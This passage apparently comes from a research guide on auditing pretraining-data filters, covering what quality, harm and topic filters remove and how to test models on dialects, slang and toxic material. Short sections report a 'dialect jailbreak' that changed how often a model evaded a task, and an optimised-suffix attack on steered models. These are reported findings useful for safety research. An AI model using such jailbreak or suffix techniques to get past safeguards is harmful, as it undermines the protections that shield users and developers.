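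Combining the two judgements can hide both effects. The Wikipedia-based classifier has a keep-rate ratio of 1.04 for women, and the Shutterstock list has one of 0.98. If they act independently, a developer who applied both would get a ratio of 1.02 and could report almost equal keep rates for men and women. A merged score would give the auditor only that final figure, while separate scores would show that each judgement favours a different group and let the auditor check what kind of text each one removes.

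These opposite losses don't make up for each other, because they probably involve different text. Among Western women, the harm filters most often removed text about pornographic actors, an occupation that isn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. For post-colonial women, "model" rose into the top five in the removed text. For men, the occupations in the removed text were similar to those in the unfiltered text. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't do this analysis for the quality filters, so we don't know which men those filters removed or why.

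The Shutterstock figures may understate the gap, because sentences about men called Dick probably raised the removal rate for men even when they had no sexual content. All the results also cover only people with a Wikidata entry, so they leave out sentences about an unnamed nurse or a woman referred to only as "she".

### Labelling topics

An audit by topic needs a label for every document. Wettig and colleagues built a public tool for this, WebOrganizer, which gives each web page one of 24 topics, such as health or travel, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or comment section. They had a large Llama model label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers on those labels. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) applies the same two sets of labels to Romanian text.

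As with dialects, the auditor can divide a topic's share of the text after filtering by its share before. If a filter keeps 9 per cent of all text, and travel pages fall from 4 per cent of the text to 1 per cent, then it keeps about 2 per cent of travel pages.

To compare FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues automatically grouped pages by meaning. Educational filtering reduced the shares of business, finance and law, of travel and real estate, and of entertainment. These losses are relative, since a topic's share can also fall because other topics survive better. But the filter kept only 9 per cent of FineWeb, so the absolute losses are large too.

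Automatic clustering captures topics better than kinds of writing. Wettig and colleagues compared automatic clusters with their own labels, using a measure that runs from 0, when two sets of labels are unrelated, to 1, when they match. The clusters scored 0.46 against the labels for topic but only 0.13 against the labels for kind of writing. An auditor who relied on clusters might see that a filter kept many cooking pages but miss that it kept the recipes and dropped the conversations.

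Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from its choice of topics and formats. They copied each filter's mix of topics and formats, but picked pages at random within it. The copied mix gave models 84 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement on nine benchmarks, and 35 per cent of DCLM's. Much of FineWeb-Edu's benefit therefore comes from favouring certain topics and formats, while DCLM's depends more on which pages it selects within them.

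That preference can make a model worse at some tasks. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a description of an everyday situation, FineWeb-Edu's filter reduced accuracy from 57.5 to 56.0 per cent. Accuracy rose to 62.5 per cent when the team set a mix of topics and formats, chosen partly to suit that benchmark, and used the filter only to rank pages within it. A mix chosen for HellaSwag alone gave more weight to home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and tutorials. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Training on FineWeb-Edu produced better results on school and science questions, while training on DCLM's more conversational data produced better results on HellaSwag and common-sense questions.

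### Removing whole topics

A developer can also drop a subject deliberately. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, made by the Latvian company Tilde. After removing blacklisted sites, the team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian-language text. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with a statistical method that groups texts by the words they tend to share, then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

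The paper gives a serious reason for this. It cites investigations of a pro-Russian network of more than 190 websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into language models' training data than to reach readers. In one audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

Russian law also limits what people can write. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and other laws restrict favourable speech about LGBT people. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian web text on these subjects therefore leans towards the state's view, and that a model trained on it would learn that view as normal. They did not remove these topics in other languages, where writers can disagree more freely.

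This is a good argument for filtering Russian text about the war with special care, but a weaker one for deleting everything on a topic. Deleting a cluster removes all its documents, including the accurate and well-written ones. The clusters reflect vocabulary, not opinion, so an exiled journalist's report from the front could end up in the same cluster as a state broadcaster's. Many people also write in Russian from countries where those laws don't apply. "History" is broader still, and could include family memoirs and school essays about the Middle Ages.

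Bergmanis and colleagues accept that their topic filter may have removed social and cultural detail, for example from forums. They didn't train a comparison model without the filter, because of the cost, and they didn't test for political bias, because suitable tests don't exist for most of their languages. As a result, they measured neither the filter's benefit nor the loss.

An auditor could estimate how many of the deleted documents were propaganda by asking Russian speakers from several countries to label a few hundred of them. If half were not propaganda, the filter would have removed about 2.5 per cent of all the Russian documents without the justification the team gives. That would be a reason to replace the topic filter with a classifier for propaganda.

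### Labelling registers

Pages on the same topic can differ in register, or kind of writing. A diabetes forum, a hospital leaflet and a patient's diary are all about health, but filtering by a quality score may keep only the leaflet. Topic labels alone would not show this loss, so the auditor needs register labels too.

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a large web collection in which every document has a label for its register, or kind of writing. The classifier that assigned the labels has 25 classes in nine main groups, including narrative, opinion, interactive discussion and how-to instructions. According to *propella-1* (2026), a later version of the collection also has quality labels, so an auditor could compare the register and quality labels without building a new classifier.

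In the English data, 23.6 per cent of documents have more than one register label. A recipe blog, for example, may tell a family story before the instructions. If the auditor gave each page only one label, a filter that dropped the storytelling recipes and kept the plain ones might appear to treat recipes well. Mixed pages should therefore have their own keep rate.

### The same content in two styles

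Register labels can show that a score drops forum posts more often than encyclopedia entries, but the forum posts may also contain less information. Matched pairs, like those used for dialects, avoid this problem because both texts in a pair have the same content.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran a large test of this kind by rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia. The average score rose from 1.17 to 1.60 on one educational classifier and from 1.18 to 1.59 on another, and both increases were larger than the increase on FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The researchers also sorted the pages into 26 subject areas and scored the original and rewritten versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The average score rose in every area.

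The effect varied greatly by page. A personal review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, enough to pass a threshold of 2 but not FineWeb-Edu's usual 3. An invitation to join in writing haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson plan on binary code, which already read like teaching material, barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

Rewriting moved about 6 per cent of pages from rejected to accepted, which is a large share given that FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9 per cent of its source text. If few pages moved the other way, rewriting would raise the keep rate from about 9 to 15 per cent, so the original versions would have a keep-rate ratio of about 0.6. This estimate is rough because the 9 per cent is a share of tokens, while the 6 per cent is a share of documents.

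The rewriting changed more than style. The model was told to add no facts, but its version of the binary lesson ends with a new sentence recommending the activity to educators. A language model may also correct spelling, remove clutter and clarify confusing passages, whatever style it aims for. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz included no control for these changes.

*Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of the gap in essay scores between students from different social backgrounds, uses a suitable one. Besides rewriting essays to match a particular level of style, it has a model make a neutral paraphrase that preserves the meaning without aiming for any style. An auditor can use the same design:

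1. Take pages from several registers and make a neutral paraphrase and an encyclopedia-style version of each.
2. Have readers check a sample for added, missing or altered facts.
3. Score all three versions at the developer's own threshold.
4. Subtract the paraphrase's score from that of the encyclopedia version to estimate the effect of style.
5. Repeat the test in the other direction, by turning encyclopedia entries into forum posts.

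If the original averaged 1.19, the paraphrase 1.35 and the encyclopedia version 1.49, then only 0.14 of the 0.30 increase would be due to the encyclopedia style. The other 0.16 would come from having a language model rewrite the page at all.

Some effect of style is intended. FineWeb-Edu's prompt mentions disorganised presentation and incoherent writing at its second level, and includes "a clear and consistent writing style" at its fourth, so a page should score somewhat higher when it becomes easier to follow. But the tea review was already easy to follow, and the rewrite mainly replaced "I" with "the user" and added a heading.

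The large model whose ratings were used to train the classifiers may share the preference. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 documents with the same prompt, and the students scored them 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model did. The documents were among those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary pages.

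### What models learn from each register

Losing a register matters more if a model learns something from it. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using either a single register or an equal mix of several. They used HPLT text that had been deduplicated but had little other cleaning, so that earlier filters would distort the comparison less. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

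| Training text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All registers in their natural proportions | 45.7 |
| Descriptions of people and things | 45.2 |
| Opinion, such as reviews and opinion blogs | 44.7 |
| How-to instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1 |
| News | 41.8 |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 39.3 |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8 |
| Mix of instructions, description and pages that combine instructions with information | 46.6 |
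| The same mix with opinion added | 47.5 |
| With opinion and narrative added | 47.2 |
| With opinion, narrative and discussion added | 46.4 |

Opinion text on its own did as well as instructions, and adding it to the first mix produced the best model in the study, ahead of a model trained on FineWeb, which scored 46.6. Opinion text helped most with common-sense questions. News did badly, although classifiers like GPT-3's tend to score it highly. The text that a quality score favors can therefore be quite different from the text that helps a model.

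Adding discussion lowered accuracy by almost a point, but this doesn't prove forum text is harmful. The team kept the total amount of text fixed and gave each part an equal share, so discussion replaced some of the opinion and instructions. The model with discussion still did better than the one trained on all registers in their natural proportions. Each mix had only one training run, and differences of less than a point could be due to chance.

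The scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks, which use multiple-choice questions to test science, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. None of them tests whether a model can write a poem or hold a conversation. Myntti and colleagues point out that the low score for lyrics doesn't make lyrics useless. A developer who dropped every low-scoring register in this table might never notice what the model had lost.

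### Which losses researchers have measured

These experiments tested quality filters, harm filters and deliberate topic removal separately, and none tested a merged score. A merged score could cause the kinds of losses found with each. The table sorts the losses by strength of evidence.

| Subject or kind of writing | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Named women | C4's word list removed 4.0% of mentions, against 2.2% for men | Measured, though some of the text was pornographic |
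| Named men | A quality classifier removed 44% of mentions, against 33% for women | Measured, cause unknown |
| Russian text on war, history, geopolitics and LGBT matters | Tilde deleted whole clusters, about 5% of Russian documents | Measured, share of propaganda unknown |
| Entertainment, business and travel | Smaller shares in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb | Measured for this filter |
| Comment sections and creative writing | DCLM's filter keeps far more than FineWeb-Edu's | Measured as a difference between filters |
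| Transgender people and Central America | Higher flag rates among sentences that filters had already flagged | Suspected for ordinary web text |
| Reviews and personal writing | Scores rise after encyclopedia-style rewriting | Suspected, no keep rate by register |
| Lyrics and poems | No filter test, and no benchmark for the skills they teach | Suspected |

Among the suspected losses, auditors should test reviews and personal writing first. Opinion text improved Myntti and colleagues' models, and the tea review suggests that an educational score may reject such text largely for its style. The HPLT labels already identify opinion pages, so an auditor could run the FineWeb-Edu classifier on a sample of those pages and calculate the missing keep rate without training a model.

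## Testing how well the model handles the language that was dropped

A filter can drop most of a community's writing without making the model much worse at handling it, because the model may learn enough from what remains. So an auditor who has measured keep rates still has to test the trained model. The test that takes the least work is measuring how well the model predicts text from each group. Giving it the same task in two dialects takes more work, because someone has to write the second version. The auditor can also test what the model associates with people who write in a dialect. Asking speakers to rate the model's answers usually takes the most time and money.

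### Predicting text from each group

The auditor calculates the model's bits per byte (BPB) separately on unseen text from the affected group and from a comparison group. A high BPB means the model predicts the text poorly, but it may still understand it, since song lyrics and lists of names are hard to predict in any dialect.

Both sets should contain the same kinds of text. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) uses two public collections of AAL that would suit this test, one of transcripts of interviews with 272 speakers born between 1890 and 2005 and one of tweets. An auditor would need comparable interviews and tweets in standard English, and would have to check that the public collections weren't in the training data.

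The two sets can also differ in subject matter. Matched pairs avoid this, but the translated versions may sound unnatural. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) uses unmatched tweets by real speakers of each variety, which preserves the natural links between dialect and topic but means that part of any gap may come from the topics.

Using machine translation to produce the comparison text can also distort the measured effect of dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 tweets in African American Language (AAL) and on standard English versions written by Gemini. Llama-3.1-70B had a perplexity of 67.7 on the tweets and 15.5 on the standard versions. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, so these are about 6.1 and 4.0 bits. But people wrote the tweets, and machine-written text tends to be easy for language models to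 predict. The dataset also includes machine translations of the standard versions back into AAL, and comparing those with the standard versions would give a fairer estimate of the effect of dialect.

BPB can exaggerate the gap between two dialects when one expresses the same thing in fewer bytes. Suppose a model needs 20 bits to encode either "He running" or "He is running". The AAL version is 10 bytes, so its BPB is 2.0, while the standard version is 13 bytes, so its BPB is about 1.5. For matched texts, the auditor should therefore report total bits as well.

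### Queer slang and 25 data recipes

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) used BPB to test how well models handle queer slang. The researchers took terms from glossaries and Wiktionary and searched for them in Reddit posts, podcast transcripts and subtitles. Many of the terms, such as "mother" and "read", also have ordinary meanings, so GPT-5 Mini first picked out sentences that seemed to use the slang sense. The researchers read 5,973 of these and kept 3,405 that used the slang sense and were harmless, covering more than 500 terms. Community volunteers, 33 in all, then checked the labels on a sample of about 12 per cent. They mostly agreed with the lead researcher about meaning but agreed less often about harm.

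The team tested 1-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a set of comparable models trained on 25 data recipes. With every recipe, the models predicted African-American and Latine (Latin American) slang worse than slang with no particular ethnic origin. They also predicted non-binary and drag slang worse than slang from other queer communities. These results overlap, because African-American drag and trans communities coined many drag terms, including "shade" and "slay".

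Recipes that included a Common Crawl mix generally produced better predictions for every community than those with a FineWeb mix. FineWeb's cleaning may have removed some of the slang, but the recipes weren't designed to isolate that step.

Veloso and colleagues also ran WinoQueer, a test of bias against LGBTQ+ people that draws on concerns the community raised. Across the 25 recipes, the bias score correlated at −0.34 with BPB on the slang, so models that seemed less biased tended to predict the slang worse. The evidence for this trade-off is weak (p = 0.09), and the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.67 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship. But the interval excludes a strong positive correlation, so an auditor can't assume that a model with a good bias score also handles the community's language well.

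A filter that removed every page mentioning queer people could cause such a mismatch, since the model would see fewer stereotypes and less slang. Veloso and colleagues suggest that recipes with more text about queer people also contain more stereotypes, because hostile people or outsiders wrote much of it. They tested whether better text would help by training a 1-billion-parameter model further on 80 per cent of their sentences. Its BPB on the other 20 per cent fell from 1.61 to 1.34, and its bias score fell for every group. The split was random, so the model had probably seen many of the test terms during training. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer can reduce bias and improve predictions at the same time.

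### Toxicity flags, quality scores and slang

The Dolma dataset's toxicity classifier flagged 7.81 per cent of the harmless sentences as toxic, and a version of HateBERT from the ToxiGen project flagged 31.16 per cent. Reclaimed slurs caused some of these false alarms, as did expressions such as "throw shade" and "drag family".

A classifier can have a low false-alarm rate and still miss most harmful text. On a separate set of 790 sentences, half of them harmful, Dolma's classifier caught 29 per cent of the harmful ones and HateBERT caught 80 per cent. Dolma's classifier raised fewer false alarms largely because it flagged less text of every kind.

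In an appendix, Veloso and colleagues compared the scores from Dolma's quality and toxicity filters with the BPB of a model trained on Dolma, for each term with at least ten examples. Toxicity scores had no significant correlation with BPB, while quality scores had a negative one. Terms in sentences with lower quality scores tended to have a higher BPB, which means the model predicted them worse.

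The figure's caption attributes the correlation to the filter removing low-quality examples, "leading to a lower BPB". But a lower BPB would mean better predictions, so this explanation fits the reported correlation only if "lower" should be "higher".

The corrected result fits the idea that quality filtering removed slang the model needed, but doesn't prove it. A quality classifier and a language model could both score a sentence poorly simply because it is unlike most web text, even if the filter had removed nothing.

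### The same task in two dialects

A task with a known answer shows whether poor predictions matter to users. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), 13 AAL speakers rewrote 1,216 problems in coding, mathematics, logic and planning. Other AAL speakers checked that the new versions sounded natural, and people who didn't speak AAL checked that no essential information had changed. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, for some of the models tested.

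| Model | Standard English | AAL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3 | 59.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | 53.0 | 42.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 45.6 | 41.0 |

The average across all the models fell from 59.7 to 52.9 per cent. GPT-4o sometimes misread an instruction that began "you gon' write a python function" as a statement. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its gap from nearly 12 points to about 4, so much of the original loss can't have come from a complete lack of AAL in its training data.

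The researchers also added spelling mistakes to the standard problems until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAL versions. The larger models still did worse on the AAL versions than on the misspelled ones, so an auditor can't infer a loss in accuracy from BPB alone.

Generating dialect questions by rule is cheaper than having speakers rewrite them, but Lin and colleagues found that it also reduced accuracy less. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* used rules to convert three sets of questions into six varieties of English and tested three models. In the AAL versions, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 3.6 points on yes-or-no questions and by 1 point or less on science questions. On MMLU, the change ranged from a 2.3-point fall to a 0.1-point rise.

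The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 20 per cent, counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. This can make guessing look like a dialect problem. Gemma-2B scored 34.1 per cent on MMLU in both standard and Singaporean English. In Singaporean English it missed 21.6 per cent of the questions it had got right in standard English, so it must have gained about as many correct answers on questions it had got wrong. Many of its answers were probably guesses, since each question has four options and guessing alone would score 25 per cent.

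The overall averages can mislead too. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MMLU appears to fall 6.1 points in Chicano English, from 71.5 to 65.4 per cent. But the paper compares accuracy on all 11,672 original questions with accuracy on only the 6,772 that the rules changed. The model kept 95.2 per cent of its correct answers when the dialect changed. If the changed questions had originally been as easy as the rest, it would have scored at least 68 per cent on them in Chicano English, so part of the drop comes from those questions being harder to begin with.

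In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, a study of Egyptian Arabic, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems. They compared the prestigious Cairo dialect with the less prestigious Sa'idi dialect, using the same questions for both. They also made a control version that replaced the dialect features with meaningless forms.

On one set of 13,400 questions, a model called NileChat scored 43.5 per cent in Cairene, 43.1 per cent in Sa'idi and 41.2 per cent with the meaningless forms. When the questions changed from Cairene to Sa'idi, it lost about 1,870 correct answers, or 32 per cent of those it got right in Cairene, and gained about 1,805, or 31 per cent of those it got right in Sa'idi. The net loss of 65 measures the effect of dialect, while the other changed answers show how easily small differences in wording affect this model.

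Eida and colleagues found that most gaps in question-answering scores between Cairene and Sa'idi Arabic were under 2 points when they changed one feature at a time, and the largest was 3.9 points when they changed several. The same models showed a much stronger preference for Cairene in their sentence probabilities. Four of the five models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80 per cent of the time, even though the sentences came from Sa'idi speakers. A model can therefore assign lower probability to a dialect and still answer questions in it almost as well.

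The best current models may have smaller gaps than these older or smaller ones. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, tested models on 400 real hospital cases, each written in six styles, including a dialectal one. In Chinese, Claude Fable 5.2 diagnosed 97.5 to 98.2 per cent of cases correctly, depending on the style, and GPT-6.2 Astra 97.9 to 99.1 per cent. The accuracy of Gemini 4 Carbon, Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol also varied by less than 3 points across styles. The results in English were similar.

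With scores this close to 100 per cent, the cases could have been too easy to show a difference, but the scores of a much weaker model, Gemma 3 4B, also varied little, from 63.2 to 65.6 per cent. The test couldn't show whether a patient's way of speaking affects what the model asks next, because each record already contained all the relevant facts. The dialect also came from rewritten medical records, not from patients.

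Xia also shows how scoring can create a false gap. When patients wrote in non-standard styles, the models repeated the patients' own words instead of using standard medical terms. A check that looked for the standard terms therefore wrongly suggested that these styles reduced the information in the answers by 6.85 points. An auditor who scores open answers by keyword could make the same mistake with dialect.

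### What the model assumes about speakers

A model can understand a dialect and still treat its speakers unfairly. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tests for this with 260 statements in standard American English, AAL, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Abdullah and Orji told ten models what a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate had said, then measured the probability each model assigned to adjectives such as "reliable" or "shady" as descriptions of that person.

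On average, AAL and Pidgin made negative adjectives more probable than standard American English did, while Nigerian Standard English made them less probable. "Shady" was 74 per cent more probable for an AAL-speaking neighbour, and "corrupt" was 68 per cent more probable for a Pidgin-speaking tenant. Some of these changes may be noise, because "loud" and "quiet" both became more probable for a Pidgin-speaking roommate. Replacing the dialect statements with trivial ones, such as liking red or blue, also produced differences that were only modestly smaller.

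Across the four varieties Abdullah and Orji compared, average perplexity had a correlation of 0.923 with negative judgements. With only four points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The result seems to conflict with *SLAyiNG*, where models with better predictions tended to have worse bias scores. But Veloso and colleagues compared 25 models on one community's slang, and their bias test concerns named groups rather than people who use a dialect.

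An auditor should therefore test dialect and stated identity separately. Haq and Saldías (2026) did this in *Dialect vs Demographics*, using more than 24,000 responses from two models. They asked each model to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated their race or nationality, and in others the instruction was in AAL or Singaporean English.

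One of the models, Gemma 3 12B, often evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. With about 2,200 prompts in each condition, it evaded the task 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times when the instruction was in AAL, and 95 times when the instruction was in standard English with no stated identity. AAL therefore slightly increased evasion compared with the standard English control, and the main effect came from stating an identity. The paper calls the drop from 630 to 116 a "dialect jailbreak". The study used only one AAL instruction, beginning with "Yo", so a different wording might change the result.

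Both experiments can show different treatment, but neither measures how well a model understands a dialect. Different treatment may come from stereotypes in the training data or from later safety training, even if the filter removed none of the group's own writing.

### Asking speakers

Speakers can notice problems that automatic tests miss, such as a condescending tone or a clumsy imitation of their dialect. Abdullah and Orji describe an earlier experiment in which native speakers of ten varieties of English rated answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-4 understood the minority varieties better, but its stereotyping was 18 percentage points higher, which a task test alone would have missed.

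In a blind comparison, raters don't know which model wrote which answer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports a test in which three AAL speakers compared continuations of 200 texts from each model before and after an adjustment meant to match its writing to the user's dialect. They judged the adjusted version the better match for the dialect in 73.0 per cent of comparisons and the original in 9.8 per cent. They also judged 35.2 per cent of the original continuations exaggerated, against 5.1 per cent of the adjusted ones. The raters were members of the research team, so an auditor should repeat the test with outside speakers.

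Raters should judge whether an answer is correct and respectful separately from whether it uses the dialect. The same paper cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a model used AAL, so an answer in standard English may be what a user wants.

### Separating the filter from other causes

None of these tests shows why a gap exists. The table lists explanations other than the filter that an auditor needs to check.

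| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce source text | Count the group's documents just before the score is applied | There are few documents to begin with |
| Tokenisation | Compare texts that split into similar numbers of tokens per byte | The gap shrinks |
| Post-training | Test the model before and after this stage | The gap appears or grows after it |
| Artificial test items | Repeat the test with speakers' own writing | The gap shrinks |

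Some evidence points to post-training, the stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested adding a fixed pattern to the models' internal activity without retraining them. This made the models choose an AAL continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often when the preceding text was in AAL. They must already have learned something about the dialect, so filtering can't have removed all the AAL from their training text. But their perplexity on AAL fell by only 3.5 to 13.3 per cent, which left most of the prediction gap in place.

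Successful retraining is harder to interpret. In *DialectLLM* (2026), fine-tuning two models on dialogues in several dialects raised their accuracy on the paper's own dialect test from about 30 to about 90 per cent. One of the models reached 93 per cent on one task with only a tenth of the roughly 365,000 training examples. The training may have brought out knowledge the models already had, or taught them what pretraining had left out.

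Strict filtering doesn't always produce an unusually large gap. Microsoft trained the Phi-3 models on carefully selected "textbook" data. In Lin and colleagues' test, Phi-3-Small lost 10.9 points in AAL, but Phi-3-Mini lost only 4.6 and Phi-3-Medium 5.9, about as much as Llama-3.1-70B.

If the filter is responsible for the model's poor handling of a language variety, that variety should be reasonably common just before the score is applied and much rarer afterwards. The model should already predict it poorly before post-training, and the performance gap should remain when the auditor tests on speakers' own writing and adjusts for tokenisation. Among varieties that started with similar amounts of text, those that lost the most should have the largest gaps.

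Suppose dialects A and B each have 100,000 documents before filtering, and the filter keeps 9,000 from A and 1,000 from B. If the model's BPB is 0.08 higher for A than for standard English and 0.25 higher for B, the filter is a plausible cause of the difference between A and B. If the gap is 0.20 for both, something other than the filter probably matters more. B might also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to filtering, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with many pairs of dialects or slang terms.

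The data behind *SLAyiNG* would suit this test because the Dolma filters and the model trained on Dolma are both public. An auditor could count each slang term before and after the quality filter and check whether the model is worst at predicting the terms that lost the most occurrences. A positive result would justify training matched models with and without the filter. It would not show that merging safety with quality caused the loss, since a score for quality alone could remove the same text.

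## Testing what the model can do with harmful and sensitive material

Developers usually remove hateful, sexual or violent text so that the model will write less of it. But a model may need some of that text to recognise abuse, answer questions about it or put it in a story. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, toxicity filtering made models slightly worse at identifying toxic text. An auditor can test six behaviours that may suffer when a quality score also filters for safety.

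| Behaviour | Test material | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising hate speech | Hateful and harmless posts about the same groups, including hate without slurs | Share of hateful posts caught, and of harmless posts flagged |
| Telling a reclaimed slur from an attack | Posts containing the same slur, labelled by members of the group | Agreement with the labels, next to members' agreement with each other |
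| Answering on sexual health, abuse, self-harm and drug risks | Harmless and dangerous questions on the same subject | Refusals of each kind, and accuracy of the answers |
| Representing contested political views | Requests to state each side's case | How often supporters of that side accept the answer as their view |
| Writing cruel characters | Scenes with heroes and villains | Faithfulness to each character |
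| Being steered away from toxic output | Models with and without the filter, given the same post-training | Remaining toxicity, and loss of general ability |

A reclaimed slur is an insult that some members of the group it targets now use among themselves, often with pride or affection. The link to pretraining filters is an inference for reclaimed slurs, political views and cruel characters, but for the other three behaviours researchers have changed the pretraining data and measured some of the effects.

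### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training text makes a model easier to steer away from toxicity. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. They raised 4chan's share from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 and trained each version twice.

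Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A language model represents concepts as directions in its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap.
2. A concept that is rare in the training text overlaps more with the others.
3. Pushing the model away from an overlapping "toxicity" direction disturbs unrelated concepts too, so strong suppression damages the model.
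4. More toxic text gives toxicity a more distinct direction, and the developer can then suppress it with less damage.

The evidence for the second step comes from a toy model with *N* = 12 features in *M* = 4 dimensions. The team defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions along the same line. At least one pair of features must have a similarity of √[(*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)] or more by this measure, which is 0.43 here. Typical features had an entanglement of about 0.8. Rare features were more entangled, but the difference shrank as the team added examples of them.

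For the fourth step, the team trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of the 384 attention heads in the OLMo models to separate toxic from harmless sentences in ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25 per cent 4chan data than in the one with none. That gain is small, but the model with 4chan data also had more heads with very high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the best 30. The team measured entanglement itself only in the toy model, so the evidence for this step is indirect.

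They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including a prompt asking for respectful text; steering, which shifts the activations of the chosen heads while the model writes; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common post-training method that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Perspective API scored the output from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. The table's last column gives the model's prediction loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means more damage to general ability.

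| Training text and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
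| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| C4 only, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model before treatment, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the C4 model given the same treatment. Steering also did more damage to the 4chan model, so the fairest comparison is between models with similar losses. The 4chan model with medium steering had nearly the same loss as the C4 model with strong steering. It was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

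The DPO result matters more to most developers because DPO is an ordinary post-training method. With DPO, results improved on both tests with almost no added downside. The benefit was much smaller with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. There, the ToxiGen scores were 37.6 for the 4chan model and 39.3 for the C4 model.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each with a suffix optimised to make the model comply. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on the 4chan model and 46 per cent on the C4 model. The difference is 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

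### Does it hold for ordinary filters and larger models?

Training data that is 10 per cent 4chan contains far more toxic text than a filter would normally remove. In the sample that Mendu and colleagues labelled, hate and violence made up 0.3 per cent of FineWeb. Raising 4chan's share of the training data from 0 to 5 per cent lowered the ToxiGen score after DPO by about 5 points. If the effect is proportional, restoring 0.3 per cent would lower the score by about 0.3 points, which is too little to notice. The first few toxic documents might matter more than later ones, but the experiment had no model between 0 and 5 per cent to test this.

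4chan also contains slang, jokes and argument that C4 lacks, so some of the benefit could come from informal writing of any kind. A comparison with a model trained on the same amount of harmless forum text would show how much.

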